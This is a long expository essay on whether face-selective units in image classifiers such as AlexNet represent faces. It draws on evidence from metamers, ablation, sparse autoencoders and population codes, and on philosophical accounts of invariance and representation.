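In the two-pixel example, the response p + 2q rises fastest in the direction (1, 2). If Δ is (−0.6, 0.8), the formula gives (−0.8, 0.4). Adding this to the pixel values changes them from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.5. The response stays at 1.1. In a real network, the direction of fastest rise changes as the image changes, so the method takes small steps and corrects any loss of confidence.

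In one case, a photograph of a goose was gradually changed to look like a Scottish terrier, while a standard ResNet-50 continued to classify it as a goose with high confidence. Across about 1,000 starting photographs with five target images each, the final images typically differed from their targets by less than 1% of the brightness range.

Such an image is also an adversarial example of the terrier, since a tiny change to the terrier produces the answer "goose". But the network's confidence in the original class averaged 96% along a straight line from the original photograph to the final image, whereas it fell almost to zero along the corresponding line for standard adversarial examples. The images that keep the response therefore form connected regions that reach into other categories, at least for readout units.

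Making a network less sensitive can make it too invariant. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely to keep the same answer when a change altered the true class. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite a digit classifier guaranteed to be 87% accurate even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. Changes within that limit could turn one digit into another, and they reduced the classifier's agreement with people to 60%.

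This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise. But Feather and colleagues also found that, among 25 adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to adversarial examples did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Adversarial training can remove some of the tolerances that a network does not share with people and still make it insensitive to changes that matter to them.

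### Whether such images matter in practice

If a unit fires on even one image that people would not call a face, the set of images it fires on differs from the set that people call faces. Such an image counts against the unit's selectivity for faces, but not against its invariance, which is whether it keeps responding to faces when size, pose, lighting and setting change.

There may also be images that keep a response in the human visual system but do not show the category. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot search a person's visual system for such images as they can search a network. But they argue that these images are not inevitable in a system that recognises objects, because changes in training and design made networks' metamers more recognisable.

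*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) leaves the question open. When its search targeted a model, that model's labels matched people's at close to the chance rate, while untargeted models' labels matched more often. A similar search targeting one person might also find images that the person labels differently from everyone else.

If a unit fires on 90% of the faces and 2% of the other photographs in a collection, finding a million strange images outside that collection that also make it fire changes neither number. Someone could keep the name "face unit" by arguing that such images never occur in practice. But the name would then mean only that the unit separates faces from the other things in that collection, not that it responds to faces as such. Researchers would have to check the separation again for images from a different source.

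Some readout units also respond to images that do not show their category. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched about 9 million real photographs for ones that networks assign to a class not shown in the photograph. Four ImageNet classifiers all labelled bird feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of ImageNet's classes. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

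The evidence for hidden units is less systematic, but flowers printed on an ordinary blanket in front of a webcam activated channel 2 of conv5, and unit 4e:55 responds to the corner of a pool table.

Such photographs may still be rare. For three classes they examined closely, Neuhaus and colleagues found between 77 and 179 such photographs each. Even 179 in 9 million is about one in 50,000, although they checked at most 625 candidates per class and probably missed some. Their search also selected for errors, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate.

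How rare these images are depends on where the camera is. A wildlife camera pointed at a bird feeder would take thousands of pictures of the feeder without a hummingbird, and a classifier with an excellent score on ImageNet could get most of them wrong. Someone trying to fool the network could also choose such images deliberately, however rare they are. A false-alarm rate for channel 151 measured on ImageNet would have the same limits. It would apply to a new camera only if that camera photographed a similar mix of things without faces.

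## Whether single units or groups of units carry the category

The tests described so far measure what activates a unit. A unit could pass all of them and still have almost no effect on the network's output, because later layers may give its activation little weight. Even a unit that affects the output may be only one of many that carry the category.

### Switching units off

Ablation means switching a unit off to see what the network can no longer do. Researchers hold the unit's activation at a fixed value, usually zero, for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure accuracy again. Morcos and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when they held units at their average activation than when they held them at zero.

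*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* applied ablation to the VGG-16 scene classifier that contains the airplane unit. For each of the 365 scene classes, the researchers switched off the 512 units of the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy on that class fell. They used training images to rank the units and other images to measure the effect of removing groups of them, so that units ranked high by chance would not inflate the result. Accuracy on a class measured how well the network told it apart from all the other classes, and guessing would score 50%.

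For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results of removing larger groups.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

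The other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the other 492 units lowered it by only 3.6%. The network therefore relies mostly on a small group of units to recognise a given scene.

The 20 units also help the network recognise classes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered accuracy over all classes by 0.7 percentage points. Going from recognising every ski resort to recognising none would lower it by only 100/365, or about 0.27 points, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too. This fits the study's other finding that the units that best matched a recognisable concept were important to many classes.

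The result for keeping only 20 units is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the comparison images show scenes such as kitchens or beaches, which are easy to tell from a ski resort. A network with only these 20 units might do much worse at telling ski resorts from other snowy places.

The researchers also switched off units in a network that generates pictures of churches. Switching off 20 units associated with trees removed more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added a door where a window had been, but not in the sky. The effect of a group of units can therefore depend on the activity of the other units in the layer.

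### Why selective units can seem unimportant

Morcos and colleagues' findings seem to contradict these results. They switched off units one at a time in three networks and compared each unit's selectivity index with the resulting increase in loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though mainly in the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, highly selective units mattered no more than others.

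The researchers also found that batch normalisation, a common step that rescales activations during training, made units less selective and the network more resistant to losing them. Among 200 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that focusing on them could mislead people studying how it works.

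Both sets of results can be correct because they measure different things. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off a unit that responds to beds in an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a fall of 23 points in one class lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points.

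For more than half of the units in conv5, switching off the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 percentage points on at least one class, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on that class by 50 points. Some of these large drops may be due to chance, since the researchers picked the largest drop among 365 classes for each unit. But the affected classes usually matched what the unit responded to. Removing the waterfall unit, for example, also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs.

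Removing selective units tended to cause smaller drops in overall accuracy but larger drops on the most affected class. Suppose, for example, that removing unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 30 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while removing unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. The overall drop is 0.08 points for A and 0.5 for B, so B looks six times as important, even though only A is essential to any class.

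Redundancy can also hide a unit's importance. If two units each output 6 for a face, and a later unit fires when their sum is above 5, the later unit still fires for every face when one of them is removed, but for none when both are. Removing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several units together. In the scene network of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, removing the five most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of units made almost no difference.

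Ablation also tests a network that learned with the unit in place, and a network trained without it might have performed just as well. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network could recover to within four percentage points of its original performance even after losing about 80% of the filters in its most important layers.

To test whether networks need selective units, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss function that let them raise or lower selectivity during training. In later work, raising selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial examples, while lowering it made them more resistant to ordinary image damage. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units matter for learning in the first rounds of training.

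The ablations by Morcos and colleagues provide little evidence about face units in particular. They measured selectivity for the classes a network was trained to name and left open whether the result holds for features that many classes share, such as faces. There is some evidence that it does not. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

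Researchers could test what channel 151 contributes by switching it off and measuring accuracy for each class. If the network uses the channel to find human faces, accuracy should fall for bridegrooms, whose photographs nearly always contain one. If the channel mainly helps to recognise animals, accuracy should fall more for dogs and cats. Researchers would also need to switch off other conv5 channels with similarly strong activations, to check whether losing any strong signal has the same effect. If accuracy fell only slightly, other channels might have supplied the same information.

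### Units and directions

A layer need not carry a category in one unit at all. The next layer adds up weighted activations, so it can read a combination of units as easily as a single one. Such a combination is called a direction. If a layer's activations are a₁ to aₙ, the value along a direction with weights d₁ to dₙ is:

d · a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

A single unit is a weighted combination of units in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues questioned whether single units deserve special attention. They compared the images that activated single units most strongly with the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layer, which are combinations with random weights. The images within each set seemed to share recognisable features, so they concluded that random directions were as interpretable as single units.

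This comparison relied on people's impressions of the highest-scoring images, which can make a direction look more meaningful than it is. Suppose a random direction gives a weight of 0.2 to a dog-face unit whose response can reach 100, while the layer's other units rarely exceed 5. A strong response from the dog-face unit adds 20 to an image's score, so the highest-scoring images may all show dogs even though the direction as a whole has no clear meaning.

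In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found that units match recognisable concepts in labelled images more closely than random directions do, according to Zhou, Sun and colleagues. The rectifier may explain this, because it acts on each unit separately. If two units have totals of 3 and −1, the rectifier gives 3 and 0. If it acted instead along two directions halfway between the units' axes, the result would be 1 and 1. A network with rectifiers therefore computes something different if its axes are rotated, so training may tend to line features up with units.

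Beating random directions is a low bar, however. A carefully chosen direction might still match a category better than any unit. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such directions in the network's five early layers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a sum of features, only a few of them active at once:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

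Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *f* is the strength of one feature in the image. Gorton allowed two to eight times as many features as units.

Earlier researchers had found units in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each preferring a different orientation, but some orientations had no unit. Gorton tested the new features on drawn curves whose orientation and radius varied systematically. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to the missing orientations. A layer can therefore represent something without having a dedicated unit for it.

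Other features each captured part of a single unit's response. One unit responded to curves in two very different orientations, and the autoencoder explained its response mainly with three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty for having many active features. The combined feature became weaker and the two separate ones became stronger.

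The unit's activation can be 10 for either curve, so it cannot separate them by itself. The autoencoder can separate them because it also uses the other units in the layer. If a second unit outputs 4 for the first curve and 0 for the second, the two units together distinguish the curves. Later layers could do the same, but the experiment does not test whether they do. Because two curves are more closely related than a cat and a car, the experiment also does not refute Cammarata, who disputes that superposition explains InceptionV1's confusing units.

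Gorton gives these cases as examples and does not systematically count how many units divide in this way. The split of the double-curve unit became clearer only as Gorton changed a setting of the autoencoder, so the number of features depends partly on the method. In two of the five layers, Gorton examined only one of several parallel branches. Later experiments showed that many features were spread across branches, so this approach would have missed some.

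### How a layer keeps what one unit ignores

A network may still carry information about a face's pose at a layer where a single unit responds equally to the face from the front and in profile. Hong and colleagues found in 2016 that both the inferotemporal cortex of macaques and the top layer of a network trained to recognise objects kept information about an object's pose, size and position. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*, take this as evidence that networks recognise objects by organising such information, without having to filter it out.

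The table gives a made-up example in which unit A depends only on the object and unit B only on the view. Units C and D are the sum and the difference of A and B.

| Image | A | B | C = A + B | D = A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face from the front | 10 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Face from the side | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Mug from the front | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Mug from the side | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

In a layer made up of units A and B, A stays the same when the object turns, but B still indicates the view. A layer made up of C and D contains the same information, but both of its units change when the object turns. A later unit can recover an invariant response by computing (C + D)/2, which is 10 for both views of the face and 4 for both views of the mug. Another can recover the view by computing (C − D)/2.

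Testing units one at a time can mislead. A layer that contains an invariant unit may still encode pose in its other units, and a weighted combination of units may be invariant even when no single unit is.

Parde and colleagues measured how far real units mix such information, and first reported the results in 2020 in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*. They examined the 512 units of the layer that describes each face in a network trained to identify people. The 2021 version tested the network on 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people. For each unit, they calculated how much the person's identity, the person's gender and the viewpoint each contributed to the variation in its responses.

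| | Identity | Gender | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of a unit's variation explained | 69.1% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| Units with a statistically significant effect | 100% | 71.5% | 54.7% |
| Result with all 512 units | Near-perfect identification | 91.1% correct | Predictions within 7.35° |

The viewpoint column is a real example of what the invented units illustrate. If half the photographs were frontal and half in profile, an effect of 0.20% would mean a difference of only about 0.09 standard deviations between a unit's two average responses, so a typical unit would look almost perfectly invariant on a plot. Yet the viewpoint could be predicted to within a few degrees from the responses of all the units together. Predictions from a random sample of 32 units were no better than chance.

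Identity was much easier to recover from a few units. Parde and colleagues measured identification by how often two photographs of the same person were more alike than photographs of two different people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random samples of 16 units scored 0.95, samples of four 0.80 and samples of two 0.72. The units were only weakly correlated with each other, so they contributed different information.

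The 69.1% for identity is somewhat inflated because there were only about six photographs per person. Dividing the photographs at random into 3,531 groups would explain about 16% of the variation. Correcting for this lowers the figure to about 63%, still hundreds of times the figure for viewpoint.

The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most and ranks them by how much the activations vary. Information about identity was mostly in the first 150 or so directions, gender in roughly the next 50 and viewpoint in those after about 200. Single units mixed all three kinds of information. Parde and colleagues concluded that single units' responses are a poor basis for interpreting what such a network represents.

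That conclusion may not extend to channel 151. The researchers compared faces by the angle between their lists of 512 numbers, and rotating all the axes together doesn't change this angle. Identifying faces in this layer therefore gives features no reason to line up with single units, whereas the rectifier in conv5 does give them a reason. The study also used only photographs of faces, so it tested how the network tells people apart, not how it tells faces from other things.

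Even in networks for identifying people, some units may matter more than others. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) found a subset of units that were selective for particular people and also helped to distinguish unfamiliar faces. Manipulating the network showed that these units were important for recognition. This is compatible with a distributed code, since every unit can carry some information even if some units carry more.

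The closest evidence for faces as a category comes from the AlexNet that Xu and colleagues trained without faces. Its face channels in conv5 were only weakly selective, but a classifier trained on the whole layer still recognised most faces. A layer can evidently contain most of the information needed to recognise faces without a strongly face-selective channel. Researchers could measure how much such channels add in an ordinary AlexNet by training the same classifier on its conv5 with the face channels removed.

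### Units that recur in different networks

If a face unit is more than an arbitrary way of dividing up a layer, separately trained networks should tend to develop similar ones. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that were similar across pairs of transformers. They gave both networks the same images and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other, across all images and positions. Two units counted as a match if each was the other's most highly correlated unit.

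In the visual part of the study, one network in each pair generated images and the other was trained to analyse them. The networks had between about 80 million and 5 billion weights and other learned settings, and between 40,000 and 600,000 units. The number of matched units, *R*, grew with the number of units, *N*, according to a power law:

R = cN^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the share of units with a match falls by about 60%. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size, so the matching method alone does not produce the pattern.

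These matches are further evidence against treating units as random directions. If training placed features along arbitrary directions, two networks with different designs and tasks would be unlikely to each put the same feature in a single unit. But the share of units that match shrinks as networks grow, so this evidence covers less of a larger network.

Matched units also became more selective in larger networks. Dravid and colleagues showed a language model, GPT-5.4, the 20 images that most strongly activated each of several hundred units and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. The share of matched units that passed this test rose with network size, while the share of other units fell. This is evidence that the two groups differ, but a unit that passes may still respond to other things, because its top images can fail to reveal false alarms, as they did for AlexNet's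 monarch unit.

To explain both trends, the researchers treat the clean representation of features as a limited resource. They rank features by importance, so that the feature at rank *r* has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The score sᵣ measures how well a single unit isolates that feature from others. The network then solves:

maximise Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), with Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

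Because of the logarithm, each further increase in a feature's isolation brings a smaller benefit, and κ sets how much isolation each unit can provide. In the best solution, a feature of rank r has a score of (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β).

For example, if β is 2 and the cutoff is at rank 10, the fifth feature has a score of 3 and the tenth has a score of 0. With roughly four times as many units, the cutoff moves to rank 20, the fifth feature's score rises to 15, and the tenth's rises to 3. The larger network isolates more features, and the features that were already isolated become cleaner.

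This reproduces the observed pattern but does not independently prove the explanation. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 require β to be between about 1.4 and 2, and the study takes the form of the ranking from earlier theories without measuring it in images. The model also assumes that networks have more features than units and store many of them in superposition, which Cammarata disputes.

If a face unit has a match in another network, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. But the match does not show that the unit detects faces as such, since two networks can learn the same shortcut. For example, two units that both responded to a pair of dark spots on a lighter oval would match very well, but both would also respond to an electrical socket.

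### Findings from language models

Research on language models has also returned to single units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's activity can be described about as sparsely with single units as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations at each step in one model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of the units they studied had one main role, although some were polysemantic.

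In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many units, but those units generally represented concepts related to the fact. Individual units can therefore be meaningful even when information is spread over a group.

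The number of units involved can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 models, with the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of units rose about twentyfold.

These language-model studies measure responses to text, so they do not test whether a unit's activation stays the same when an object's size, pose or lighting changes.

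## What invariance shows about learned representations

A unit's equal response to faces in every pose is not enough to establish that the network has discarded information about pose, that it has formed an abstract category of faces, or that the unit represents faces rather than merely reacting to them. In a network with no face label, it is also unclear what the unit's response should be measured against.

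### Discarding what the task does not need

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give an exact form to the idea that invariance comes from discarding detail. They use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the number of bits by which knowing *a* reduces the uncertainty about *b*. It is zero if the two are independent. Let x be the image, y its label, z the network's representation of the image (such as the activations of a layer) and n another property that affects the image, such as lighting. Their definitions are:

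nuisance: I(y; n) = 0

sufficient: I(z; y) = I(x; y)

minimal: I(z; x) is as small as a sufficient z allows

invariant: I(z; n) = 0

A nuisance therefore carries no information about the label. A sufficient representation keeps everything the image reveals about the label, and a minimal one keeps as little else as possible. For any sufficient representation, Achille and Soatto prove that:

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

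The left side is how much information the representation contains about the nuisance. The right side is how much it contains about the image, minus how much the image contains about the label. Because the label and the nuisance are independent, the information the representation needs for the label can't also be about the nuisance, so only the remaining information can be.

Suppose the task is to tell faces from mugs, and the two are equally common. Each appears in four equally common poses, two turned left and two turned right, and nothing else varies. The image then contains one bit of information about the category and two about the pose.

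| What the representation keeps | I(z; x) | Most it can reveal about pose |
|---|---|---|
| Category and exact pose | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Category and left or right | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Category only | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Achille and Soatto also show that the two sides of the inequality are equal for at least one nuisance, apart from a usually small remainder. A sufficient representation must therefore be minimal to be as insensitive to nuisances as possible.

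Parts of a network's design push it in this direction. Pooling limits how much information passes from one layer to the next, as does dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. If the later layer is still sufficient, less of what it keeps can concern nuisances. Researchers can also add a penalty for information to the loss:

loss = H(y|z) + β I(z; x)

Here H(y|z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once z is known, and β sets the penalty for each bit. Ordinary training has no such penalty. Achille and Soatto argue that it nevertheless limits how much the weights store about the training images, and that this limits the information in the activations. AlexNet can learn random labels for CIFAR-10 images, which requires memorising them. When they restricted the information in its weights, it abruptly lost this ability, as their theory predicted. This result supports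 their claims about memorisation more directly than their claims about pose or lighting.

The inequality applies to a representation that is sufficient for the label, which a whole layer can be. A single face unit is not sufficient, because it cannot distinguish 1,000 classes. A unit can also respond the same way across poses while the rest of its layer retains information about pose, as in the face-identification network of Parde and colleagues. A network can classify well without discarding any information, as the reversible classifier of Jacobsen and colleagues shows.

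Faces pose a further difficulty because whether they are a nuisance depends on the labels. Yang and colleagues found human faces in 97.5% of bridegroom photographs and 0.1% of photographs of the rock beauty, a fish. If a task has only these two classes and they are equally common, knowing whether a photograph contains a face provides 0.91 of the one bit needed to name the class. If the task is instead to separate two breeds of dog whose owners appear equally often, the same knowledge provides no information about the breed, so the face is a nuisance.

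Faces are much more common in some ImageNet classes than in others, so the presence of a face is not a nuisance variable over the full task. Pose may not be one either. If bridegrooms look at the camera more often than scuba divers do, the angle of the head carries some information about the label, and a sufficient representation may have to keep it. The labels therefore do not justify treating faces as the signal and pose as a nuisance.

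A fully minimal representation would not even contain a general face unit. Two photographs might both clearly show a bridegroom, one from the front and one from behind. A minimal representation would be the same for both, because they leave the same (negligible) doubt about the label. A face unit would respond only to the first. Finding such a unit in conv5 is therefore evidence that the layer keeps more information than the labels require. This is unsurprising in a middle layer, but it means the unit cannot be what remains after the network discards everything irrelevant to the label.

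### Abstraction by filtering and pooling

In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner (2018) connects invariance to an old problem about general ideas. In 1690 the philosopher John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture a triangle with inconsistent properties. Buckner thinks convolutional networks show how a general idea could work without being a picture.

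Buckner describes a process he calls "transformational abstraction". Filters first detect a feature in several particular forms, such as lines at different positions and angles. Pooling then merges these forms, the next filters combine the results into larger features, and these steps repeat. The pixels of a cat seen from the front may resemble those of a dog seen from the front more than those of a cat seen from behind. After enough layers, the two views of the cat should be closer together.

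He treats abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given range of classification tasks, one way of representing images is more abstract than another if it better tolerates the nuisance variation in those tasks. By this definition, channel 151 is probably more abstract than a first-layer edge detector.

A network can abstract in this sense without losing the details. Buckner cites evidence that information about pose is most accessible in the deepest layers. He also describes networks that generate pictures of chairs from different viewpoints, which shows that a network can go from a category back to particular views. A face unit could therefore belong to an abstract representation even if its layer had discarded very little information.

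Buckner's description of the mechanism overstates the role of pooling. InceptionV1's dog-head circuit combines left and right profiles through weighted sums, and vision transformers tolerate shifts without pooling between layers. Buckner accepts that other operations could serve the same function. He proposes more generally that both networks and the visual cortex alternate linear steps, which pick out features, with nonlinear steps, which add tolerance. This general account fits the evidence from image classifiers better.

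Buckner considers the objection that adversarial examples count against using networks as models of the brain. He replies that the model is meant to explain how mammals separate categories under natural conditions, so failures on unnatural images may not matter. The reply is reasonable for that purpose, but it does not help establish what a face unit has learned. A metamer that people cannot recognise helps show which features a network uses, even if no camera would record such an image.

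A unit's tolerance to changes in an image also does not show which category it responds to. Under Buckner's definition, a detector of two dark spots on a lighter oval would be as abstract as a face detector if it tolerated the same changes.

In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, Lopes (2023) argues that no amount of such processing produces a concept. His argument, which he takes from the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Jerry Fodor, starts with a red triangle, a red square and a green triangle. The red triangle resembles the square in one respect and the green triangle in another. A network can specify those respects only through other similarities among images it has seen, and those similarities need explaining in the same way. Lopes concludes that networks group things that are red-like or triangle-like, and that having the concept "red" or "triangle"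 requires an additional system of symbols.

The regress is less damaging if the question is only how a network sorts images. A unit's weights define an exact function, and the network can apply it to any image without a description of how the images are alike. With a threshold, the function picks out an exact set of images. But that set may not match the images people call faces, so Lopes's question about the respect in which things are similar still has a practical counterpart. People, cats and lions resemble one another in many respects, and the activations of channel 151 do not show which of these correctly describes what the channel responds to.

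How serious the objection is also depends on what counts as a concept. Lopes requires a concept to have a fixed content that can enter into logical relations. Buckner follows psychologists who think everyday categories such as "chair" have graded membership and no common essence, and he says he is not explaining concepts in the sense that requires shared standards of correctness. They therefore disagree less about what networks do than about whether to call it a concept.

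### Reacting and representing

A common objection to equating representation with carrying information is that anything that represents must also be able to misrepresent. Adams and Maher explain this objection with the example of a fossil in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. A fossil's size and shape carry information about the bone that formed it because they depend on that bone. But the fossil cannot misrepresent the bone. If someone mistakes the surrounding rock for part of the fossil and overestimates the bone's size, the mistake is that person's.

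If channel 151 merely carries information about whatever activates it, its firing at a lion is not a mistake. The philosopher Fred Dretske used the idea of function to explain how a representation can be wrong. A heart's function is to pump blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood reproduced more successfully, so a heart that does not pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, a sensory state represents something if its function is to indicate that thing, and it misrepresents if it occurs when the thing is absent.

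Training might give channel 151 a function, as evolution does for biological traits. The channel got its present weights through changes that reduced the loss, so its function could be to indicate whatever it indicated when it helped reduce the loss. Given ImageNet's many animal classes, responding to animal faces may well have helped, in which case firing at a lion is correct. If animal faces accounted for most of the benefit, the response to human faces could even be a by-product.

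Whether a response is an error therefore depends on the function. The table is based on the assumption that the lion, the drawing and the socket all contain two dark spots on a lighter oval.

| What the unit is supposed to indicate | Firing at a lion | Firing at a drawn human face | Firing at a socket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces | Error | Error | Error |
| Mammal faces | Correct | Error | Error |
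| Pictures or real examples of faces | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Two dark spots on a lighter oval | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Training may not determine which row applies. If the spots appeared in every face in the training images and nowhere else, detecting faces and detecting spots would have reduced the loss equally.

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), tries to distinguish perceiving from merely registering information through the senses. As Adams and Maher explain, he thinks functions are necessary for perception but not sufficient, because a sense can be useful without being accurate. An animal may survive better with a fast, inaccurate sense than with a slow, accurate one. Similarly, a unit that confuses people with lions might reduce a classifier's loss more than one that distinguishes them.

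Burge proposes that constancy is the mark of perception. When someone walks around a square table, its image on the retina keeps changing, and each image could also have come from a table of another shape. The person still sees one square table. According to Burge, the visual system does this automatically by favouring the causes that are most likely in its normal surroundings. It errs when an unusual cause produces the same input.

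Research on frogs shows how constancy differs from a simple reaction. Scientists once thought that certain cells in a frog's eye triggered feeding whenever a small dark spot moved across the retina. Later experiments showed that frogs respond to an object's real size. They try to eat small objects close by, whose images are large, and usually ignore large objects far away, whose images are small.

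Channel 151's tolerance of size is not constancy of this kind, because the channel can respond in the same way to large and small images of a head without any information about how big the head is. A frog, by contrast, has to take distance into account to respond to real size. The channel might still satisfy a version of Burge's condition if it tracked the presence of a face through changes in the image. Invariance tests support this only if other tests show that the channel responds to faces and not to a pattern that usually accompanies them. Burge also requires a biologically evolved function, so by his account an artificial unit would not qualify, however steady its response.

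Adams and Maher argue that constancy is not enough even in animals. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature and can occur without one, yet Burge does not count it as a representation. He thinks visual constancy is different because it indicates something outside the body. Adams and Maher see no reason why the distance of the cause should matter. They also don't think it matters whether the image varies, because a sphere has the same outline from every side, but seeing one is as much perception as seeing a cube.

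They also distinguish between meeting a standard that someone else applies and being able to correct oneself. A window that ought to be shut cannot shut itself, while a person who ought to be quiet can stop talking. They argue that something represents in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it is inaccurate. AlexNet's weights stay fixed after training, so channel 151 cannot correct itself after firing at a lion. Training corrected the weights only for errors in naming the 1,000 classes, so nothing penalised the channel for being wrong about faces. By this test, firing at a lion is an error only relative to the name that observers gave the channel.

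In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey objects instead that calling something a representation often explains nothing. He compares the term to the solid spheres of ancient astronomy, which explained how the stars kept their positions while circling the Earth. Copernicus retained the spheres even though the stars stood still in his theory. Ramsey thinks many scientists now call almost any inner state a representation if it has a causal role.

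One of Ramsey's targets is what he calls the receptor notion, which Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* describes as the view that a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. On this view, the mechanisms a Venus flytrap uses to detect prey would count as representations, and so would a unit that responds reliably to faces. But one can describe everything the face unit does without calling it a representation. Faces cause high activations, which raise or lower the sums in the next layer. Greater invariance doesn't answer Ramsey's objection, because it makes the unit a more reliable detector and the objection applies to reliable detectors.

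A reply to Ramsey would have to show that the unit does a job in the network that only a representation could do. Ward (2026) argues that, in general, a representation must play a particular functional role in the system it belongs to. The unit might play such a role if later layers use its activation as a stand-in for a face, combining it with signs of a suit to recognise a bridegroom or with signs of a mask to recognise a diver. Ramsey could answer that these are still only causes combining to produce an output.

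Akagi defends the receptor notion by adding the condition that scientists ascribe natural representations only to systems they regard as organisms. Whether channel 151 counts as a natural representation would then depend on how people view the whole network, and no measurement of the channel could settle that.

Part of the dispute is about what "representation" means. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) separates a relational sense, in which one thing stands for another, from a functional sense, which it uses for patterns of activation in networks and brains. Tests of selectivity and invariance are good evidence about what a pattern of activation responds to, but much weaker evidence that the pattern stands for something, such as a face.

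### Photographs, drawings and names

Different views of a face share some visual features, but a face and the person's written name share almost none. In 2005, Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported cells in the human brain that responded to both a particular person's face and their written name. One cell responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her name.

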